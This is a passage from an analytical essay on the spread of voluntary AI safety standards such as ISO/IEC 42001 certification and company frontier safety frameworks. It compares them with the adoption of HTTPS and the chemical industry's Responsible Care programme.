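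The unofficial counts suggest that the number of certificates roughly tripled in the year to mid-2026. Both the count of 350 and Aventra's October figure of "fewer than 400" are rough, and Aventra may have rounded up an older estimate, so the small rise between them may not mean that growth slowed.

Even a real slowdown could come from a shortage of auditors. ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, their rules for certifiers, only in July 2025. According to IEC (2025), these add to the general rules for bodies that audit management systems. That November, BSI became the first certifier with UK accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001. An auditor writing for CertBetter had never seen "a certification market this immature" in 13 years of work, and found that most businesses had no idea what certification would cost. These gaps meant that certification was not yet what Moore calls a whole product.

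Young standards can also grow suddenly. ISO 45001, on workplace safety, appeared in 2018, and the number of certificates rose by 392% in 2020, according to IAF's *2020 ISO Survey Results Published* (2021). By the end of 2025 there were almost 600,000. But the standard had an advantage because it replaced an older one whose holders had to switch.

Future surveys should make a stall easier to detect. UNI's *L'indagine ISO sulle certificazioni rilasciate* explains that certifiers used to contribute figures voluntarily, so a fall could mean only that fewer of them had replied. Certifiers have since uploaded more than 2.5 million certificates to a global database under a mandatory rule, according to IAF (2025). Renewals will provide another measure, since certification runs on a three-year cycle and the earliest holders must decide in late 2027 whether to renew. Microwave oven sales and most other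 AI safety standards have no measure equivalent to renewals.

### Do customers ask for it?

Some standards need little outside pressure. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi give the example of railway gauges. Trains can't run from one company's track to another's unless the gauges match, so the companies have their own reasons to agree. Standards that protect other people from harm usually need support from regulation, reputation or customers. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, who reported that few organisations were adopting the international ones, though ISO/IEC 42001 was an exception.

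The people who sell certification are more enthusiastic. Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026) refers to growing expectations from customers, regulators and investors. Aventra says in a press release that its certificate lets clients "entirely bypass" vendor reviews that take months. BSI (2026) claimed in March that demand was growing fast and that 26% of organisations were taking steps to align with the standard. If 26% of ISO/IEC 27001 holders were doing so, about 25,000 would be preparing, compared with fewer than 400 that have finished. A month later, BSI wrote that only a small number of organisations had obtained the certificate.

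Documented requirements are much harder to find than claims like these. A purchasing contract or supplier questionnaire that made the certificate a condition of sale would be good evidence of demand. So would insurance terms that set higher premiums for uncertified companies. A certificate may well shorten a questionnaire, because the buyer can skip some checks, but saving time is a weaker incentive to get certified than avoiding a lost sale.

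Roberts and Ziosi give a reason to expect weak pressure from customers. In some industries, a few dominant buyers can force their suppliers to certify, which one legal scholar called the "New Walmart Effect". General-purpose AI has customers in every sector and only a handful of suppliers, so no buyer has the leverage that browser makers had over websites. The argument applies best to companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. A small software firm with three large banks as customers would probably certify if all three asked.

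CEN-CENELEC's *IFAN publishes full report of International Standards Users Survey 2025* summarises a survey of 861 users of standards. Quality and safety were their main reasons for adopting a standard, while regulation and suppliers' requirements justified its day-to-day use. The survey covered standards in general, but it suggests that law matters even for voluntary ones.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards that will give companies that follow them a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. DQS points out that ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't by itself make a company compliant. A company that can afford only one set of audits may therefore prefer the European standards.

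### Certificates as references

Certificate holders still advertise how early they are. In June 2026 the accounting and tax firm Grant Thornton Austria presented itself as a pioneer (APA-OTS's *Verantwortungsvolle KI* (2026)). In July the cyber-defence company Snode announced that it was among the first in South Africa to be certified (ITWeb's *Snode achieves ISO/IEC 42001 certification for responsible AI governance* (2026)). Futurum's *Exprivia's ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, an analyst's comment on an Italian IT company, treats the certificate as an advantage that will shrink as competitors get their own.

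Moore's visionaries, unlike his pragmatists, value being ahead of their rivals, so the wording of companies' announcements is an easy way to track the standard's progress. ISO/IEC 42001 will have reached the pragmatists when certified companies no longer announce their certificates and companies without one have to explain why.

Some certificate holders also make poor references. KPMG International and its member firms in Australia, Spain, India and the United States are certified, according to KPMG (2025). But KPMG also sells advice on the standard, so its own certificate doubles as a demonstration for clients. A manufacturer deciding whether certification would pay for itself learns little from KPMG's example, and would learn more from another manufacturer that had won or kept a contract because of its certificate.

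### Settled questions and new ones

Roberts and Ziosi argue that formal standards bodies should concentrate on well-established, "trailing-edge" problems and leave "leading-edge" problems to faster institutions. An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to write. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Members who join late also reopen questions that the committee had nearly settled.

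Who takes part in setting standards also matters. Interviewees said some large technology companies had great influence, partly because they placed experts on several national committees, each of which has one vote. OpenAI and some other advanced AI companies were largely absent. They had no tradition of standards work, and their products don't depend on shared technical standards as internet services do.

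One possible response is to replace the formal bodies, as happened when ISO tried to write standards for the internet and lost out to a newer organisation, the Internet Engineering Task Force. Roberts and Ziosi think safety standards are different, because companies have less reason to write strict ones voluntarily, and the formal bodies already have working certification systems and links to governments. Speeding the bodies up might weaken the consensus that makes people trust them. Roberts and Ziosi therefore propose that ISO write broad management standards, while AI safety institutes and industry groups write the detailed tests.

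Their case study was fairness in language models, which they don't present as representative of other issues. Fairness is an unusually hard subject for a technical committee, because people disagree about what it means and national laws conflict. One interviewee said that following an American rule of thumb for fair selection would be illegal in Britain. Countries are more likely to agree that nobody should steal a model's weights. The argument about speed applies better to other issues, because a rule on any subject that takes three years to write would be out of date for frontier models.

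*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) examines the same division from the companies' side. It compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards, including one for medical devices. It sets ISO/IEC 42001 aside because risk management is only one part of a management system.

| Topic | International risk standards | Company frameworks |
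|---|---|---|
| Which risks to assess | A broad search for foreseeable risks | Usually a fixed list, such as cyberattacks |
| How to express risk | Likelihood and severity | Mostly what a model can do |
| When to test more deeply | Rarely specified | In some, when a model shows early signs of danger |
| Tests by outsiders | Rarely included | Often mentioned, to varying degrees |

The frameworks have no equivalent of aviation's limit on acceptable risk, which is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. No AI company can yet calculate such a number, and Ziosi and colleagues found that the frameworks seldom explain why a threshold is set where it is, or whether a "High" risk in one area is as bad as in another. They recommend combining the standards' discipline with the frameworks' specific thresholds and tests.

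ISO normally reviews a standard every five years, while Anthropic's policy went through nine versions in less than three years. A combined standard would need a stable part that auditors could certify and a technical part that somebody else could update every few months.

### Does the most popular standard constrain the least?

ISO/IEC 42001 has several hundred adopters, compared with thirteen for frontier safety frameworks. But it has reached a much smaller share of its likely adopters, and it is well behind even among the frontier developers that have signed the Seoul commitments. It does better on the first condition for self-sustaining adoption, because most certificate holders had no summit deadline to meet. As for the third condition, nobody has yet shown that a company without a certificate loses business.

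ISO/IEC 42001 also does very little to constrain frontier risk. No clause obliges a developer to withhold a model that can help someone build a weapon. That is part of the standard's appeal, since an airport and a tax adviser can both meet it. Strict rules on biological weapons would be irrelevant to nearly all of the organisations that might adopt it.

Nearly all the frontier frameworks cover securing model weights, which is expensive but also protects the company's own property. Low cost alone therefore doesn't explain which practices spread. A demanding standard could spread in the same way if the companies that paid for it also benefited from it.

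The division of labour that Roberts and Ziosi propose is one way to attempt this. A later edition of ISO/IEC 42001 could require frontier developers to run tests that a safety institute keeps up to date, and the certificate's commercial value would then help spread the tests. But customers would have to want the stricter certificate, and they mostly care about their own risks. A bank has good reason to pay more for a system that won't leak its account data, but much less reason to pay more because the supplier would cancel a profitable model to protect people who will never be the bank's customers.

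## Web encryption and Responsible Care

AI safety standards are too new to show what completed adoption looks like, but two voluntary standards from other industries are old enough. Web encryption now covers nearly all browsing. Responsible Care, a safety programme that chemical companies started after the 1984 disaster in Bhopal, India, has lasted more than three decades, although researchers have found no sign that it made its members cut pollution faster.

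### Why most websites stayed unencrypted

A browser can load a page over HTTP, which sends everything in readable form, or over HTTPS, which encrypts it. HTTPS also stops anyone on the network from altering the page and lets the browser confirm it has reached the right site. To offer HTTPS, a site needs a certificate from an organisation that browsers trust.

Engineers published a formal specification for HTTPS in 2000. Some large services switched early, including Gmail, which made it the default in 2010, but most sites did not. According to the Internet Health Report (2018), HTTPS was difficult to add, and a certificate could cost hundreds of dollars a year. Aertsen (2016), in *How to bring HTTPS to the masses?*, also blames adverse economic incentives. The site paid for the certificate, while much of the benefit went to its visitors.

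Sites also had to wait for one another. Felt, Barnes and colleagues explain in *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (2017) that browsers won't let an encrypted page load scripts from an unencrypted source. The Washington Post's homepage requested material from 41 different sources. A site like that couldn't switch to encryption without problems until its advertising networks and other suppliers had switched, so each supplier that did made encryption easier for others.

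The next table gives the share of page loads that used HTTPS. The Firefox figures for 2015 come from TechCrunch (2018) and *A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas, 2025), and the Firefox figure for August 2016 comes from Linux Today's *Let's Encrypt*. Most of the Chrome figures come from *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025).

| Date | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 38–39% | 30–45% |
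| August 2016 | 45.5% | – |
| February 2017 | Over 50% on desktop | Over 50% on desktop |
| September 2018 | 75% | – |
| About 2020 | About 80% | 95–99% |
| Late 2025 | About 80% | Little changed |

The two browsers have different users and count page loads slightly differently. Much of the remaining unencrypted traffic goes to private addresses, such as those of home routers and office networks, for which certificates are still hard to get. Excluding those addresses, at least 97% of Chrome page loads were encrypted on every major desktop system in 2025, after rounding.

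All these figures give more weight to popular sites. *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail*, a 2018 paper from Google and the University of California, San Diego, notes that most visits were encrypted because a minority of popular sites had switched. In February 2017, Felt and colleagues tested nearly a million sites and found that only 10% used HTTPS by default. So more than half of page loads were encrypted while the share of sites using HTTPS by default was still below Moore's 16% mark.

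### Free certificates and browser warnings

Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate service, issued its first certificate in September 2015. According to its parent organisation's anniversary account (ISRG, 2025), IdenTrust, an established certificate company, vouched for the new certificates so that browsers would accept them. The certificates are free, and a site's software can request and renew them automatically.

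By 2020 Let's Encrypt served nearly 192 million websites on a yearly budget of about $3.35 million, according to figures quoted in Changelog's *Let's Encrypt has issued 1 billion certificates*. That works out at

$3.35 million ÷ 192 million ≈ $0.017,

or less than two cents per website. Let's Encrypt didn't have to persuade every site owner either, because platforms such as Squarespace and Shopify added certificates to their customers' sites in bulk. In Moore's terms, it had supplied the missing parts of the whole product.

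Meanwhile, browser makers gradually made it less attractive to stay unencrypted.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2014 | Google's search engine starts to favour HTTPS sites slightly |
| April 2016 | Chrome stops sharing a user's location with unencrypted sites |
| January 2017 | Chrome and Firefox warn users about unencrypted pages that ask for passwords |
| July 2018 | Chrome labels all unencrypted pages "Not secure" |
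| October 2026 | Chrome asks all users for permission before it makes an insecure connection |

At the time of the 2017 warnings, Threatpost reported that both companies planned to extend them to every unencrypted page. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) announced the most recent step.

### Which step came before the acceleration?

In Firefox, the encrypted share grew by about 8 percentage points a year between September 2015 and August 2016, then by about 14 points a year until September 2018. Let's Encrypt's free certificates therefore came before the acceleration. Growth was already accelerating when the password warnings arrived, since the encrypted share of desktop browsing had risen by more than ten points in 2016. But Let's Encrypt didn't start the growth, because Felt and colleagues' Chrome data show encryption rising from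 mid-2014, more than a year before the first free certificate.

Large and small sites probably switched for different reasons. Among 100 of the most popular sites not owned by Google, the share using HTTPS by default rose from 24% to 44% in the year to February 2017. A few hundred dollars would have mattered little to such companies. Felt and colleagues attribute the large sites' switch to public demand and new browser features that worked only over HTTPS. Google had also announced the password warnings in September 2016, which gave sites several months to prepare. The researchers credit Let's Encrypt and publishing platforms for the switch among smaller sites. All but one of the researchers worked for Google or Mozilla, so they were partly judging their own employers' campaign.

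Promoters also used the kind of references Moore recommends. At Google's 2017 developer conference, the technology site CNET reported that its move to HTTPS had not hurt its speed, search ranking or advertising rates. According to Justia (2017), all three had improved.

Orders worked quickly where someone had the authority to give them. 18F (2017), a federal technology office, found that the government overtook the private sector in HTTPS adoption after the White House required it on federal websites.

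The most plausible account combines these causes. Free certificates made encryption practical for small sites, and browser makers gave large sites a reason to adopt it quickly. Without free certificates, browser makers would have struggled to justify warning people away from a small site that couldn't afford one.

### Why sites did not go back

A site that dropped HTTPS would save almost nothing, because its certificate is free and renews automatically. Browsers would also disable some features on the site and show a warning label. Some sites are set up so that browsers refuse unencrypted connections for at least six months, which would lock out returning visitors if these sites dropped HTTPS. Only 3% of the sites that Felt and colleagues tested had this setting in early 2017, so it explains little of the overall stability of HTTPS use.

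Browsers put more pressure on websites as more sites adopted encryption. If Chrome had warned users about most of the web, they would have learned to ignore the warnings. Thompson and colleagues write that today's high adoption makes stronger measures possible. When they tested the newest warning, the median user saw it less than once a week. Each site that switched made it easier to put pressure on the rest, whereas the earlier formula with a tipping point kept outside pressure the same however many developers adopted.

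The security researcher Troy Hunt argued in early 2017 that encryption had reached its tipping point, according to Slashdot's *HTTPS Adoption Has Reached the Tipping Point*. Adoption kept rising, but browser makers also kept adding pressure, so we can't tell whether it would have risen without that pressure. The plateau after 2020 is slightly better evidence of stability. Growth stopped well short of 100% in Firefox, but sites did not return to HTTP in large numbers. Nobody has tested whether they would stay encrypted if browsers removed the warnings, although the low cost of encryption makes a large-scale return to HTTP unlikely.

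Browser makers still have this power. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announces that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will show a full-page warning for sites whose certificates depend on an older type of key. One company can therefore set a deadline for a large part of the web without a law or a contract.

### How Responsible Care spread

The leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people and damaged the chemical industry's reputation. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Unless people lived near a plant, they didn't distinguish one company from another. An accident at one company could therefore hurt even a careful competitor, which could do little about this alone.

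Responsible Care began in Canada in the mid-1980s. By 2000, chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted versions of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. In the United States, members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, ratified the programme in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. One code required companies to keep reducing waste, but each company decided by how much. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment.

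Companies adopted Responsible Care quickly because about 130 of them in the industry took it on together. They already belonged to an association that lobbied for them, and leaving it was the only way to refuse. A company that had never joined could still free ride because, as Nash notes, outsiders enjoy many of the benefits of an association's lobbying.

By 1996, Responsible Care covered about 160 of the roughly 1,500 firms in King and Lenox's sample, or 11%. Those firms owned about a third of the plants, and the association's members produced most of the industry's output. Measured by output, the programme had already passed the early majority, even though it included too few firms to reach Moore's chasm in this period.

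### Did members cut pollution faster?

King and Lenox could check because US law requires plants above a certain size to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. They collected reports from 3,606 plants for 1987 to 1996 and weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are. The weight came from the smallest accidental spill that companies must report to the authorities:

weighted emissions = sum of (pounds released ÷ reportable spill in pounds)

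The reportable spill is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. A plant that released 10 pounds of arsenic and 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol would score

10 ÷ 1 + 5,000 ÷ 5,000 = 11.

The arsenic accounts for ten of the eleven points. King and Lenox then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and type of product, and measured how far actual emissions were above or below the prediction. They counted a company as improving if its plants became cleaner relative to similar ones.

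Companies that joined Responsible Care were already dirtier than comparable companies. The industry's total weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, but members improved more slowly than non-members in the simpler comparisons. When the researchers compared each company with its own record, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That method relies mostly on data from the few companies that joined or left, so it could easily miss a real effect. No comparison showed members improving faster than non-members.

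After 1990, progress sped up among non-members, but its pace barely changed among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. If so, staying out did put a company at a disadvantage, and joining gave it some shelter from criticism without requiring it to pollute less. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle, a student newspaper, that the industry's overall improvement came mainly from public pressure and more efficient production (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

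If members initially reported their emissions more carefully than nonmembers did, the data would have made them look dirtier than they were. Emissions are also a poor guide to accidents. Some evidence suggests that members' plants had fewer accidents in the 1990s, although estimates of the difference vary widely.

### Adding outside auditors

*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that government rules covered 13% of Responsible Care's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002. Companies had less reason to advertise a programme that mostly repeated the law. The association announced a rewrite in 2002, and from 2005 it required every member to hire an independent auditor. Members had to get certified by the end of 2007 and renew every three years. King and Lenox's study helped bring about the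 reform, according to the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, in which King describes the work.

Economists then compared the change in members' results after 2005 with the change in non-members' results over the same years. A recession or new law that affected both groups equally would cancel out. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no detectable average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Accidents are rare, so a modest effect would be hard to detect.

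The audits may explain the result, because they certified that a company had a management system, not that it polluted less. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for AI have the same limitation. Still, such audits may sometimes work. Vidovic and colleagues' 2013 draft cites two careful studies in which plants certified to ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, cut pollution more than other plants. Those plants had chosen to be audited, whereas Responsible Care required its members to be.

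Responsible Care has lasted. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits and that members' hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6% since 2017. Without a comparison with non-members, the figure doesn't show that the programme caused the fall.

### Cost, visibility and penalties

| | Web encryption | Responsible Care |
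|---|---|---|
| Cost | A free certificate and some engineering work | Depends largely on the goals a company sets itself |
| What outsiders can see | Whether each connection is encrypted | Reported emissions, but few details of management practices |
| Who could penalise a refusal | Browser makers, with warnings and lost features | The trade association, by expelling the company |

Cost doesn't fully explain why web encryption changed behaviour and Responsible Care apparently didn't. A chemical company could follow Responsible Care at low cost by choosing easy goals, but a website can't choose an easier requirement, because a browser either accepts its certificate or doesn't.

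Visibility isn't enough either. Anyone could look up a chemical plant's reported emissions, but the association did not expel members for poor performance. A board member told King and Lenox's source that its approach was a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law limits how far companies can punish one another through a trade association. Expelling a member would also have cost the association that member's fees and embarrassed an industry that was trying to look responsible. A browser maker, by contrast, loses very little by putting a warning on someone else's website.

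King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's own safety institute, whose inspectors assess each plant. The institute has twice passed its findings to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. *Policing pollution*, an Australian study of Responsible Care, similarly argues that most companies may comply voluntarily only if somebody can force the free riders to comply.

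### Where AI developers differ

The comparison with web encryption fails mainly because HTTPS is cheap and software can check it. A browser can verify a certificate in a fraction of a second, but no program can check whether a developer tested its model thoroughly enough or would really cancel a dangerous release. Delaying an AI model may also send customers to rivals, whereas encrypting a website does not.

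AI also lacks an obvious equivalent of the browser makers. Cloud providers could refuse to serve developers that have no safety framework, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft build models themselves, so they would be judging their competitors. Google was in a similar position with HTTPS because it ran both a browser and many popular websites, but it applied a technical rule that anyone could check, and its own sites already complied.

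Marking AI-generated images may be the AI practice most like HTTPS, because software can check for the mark and adding one takes little effort. It was also the 2023 White House commitment that companies kept best. But a missing mark doesn't show that a person made the image, so a browser could not simply warn users about every unmarked picture.

Responsible Care depended on chemical companies sharing a reputation, which the Bhopal disaster had damaged. The AI incidents of 2026 were embarrassing, but none was comparable to Bhopal. AI companies also have well-known products, and Anthropic presents itself as more careful than its rivals. A competitor's accident could win Anthropic customers, so it has less reason than a chemical company to help that competitor improve. A disaster that made people distrust all AI would change this. Because there are few frontier developers, the largest would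 then have enough at stake to pay for more than their share of a common programme.

The AI industry also has no public record like the one that exposed Responsible Care's weakness. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because the law required both to report the same chemicals in the same way. Researchers won't be able to use California's anonymised incident summaries to check whether developers with safety frameworks have fewer incidents than those without.
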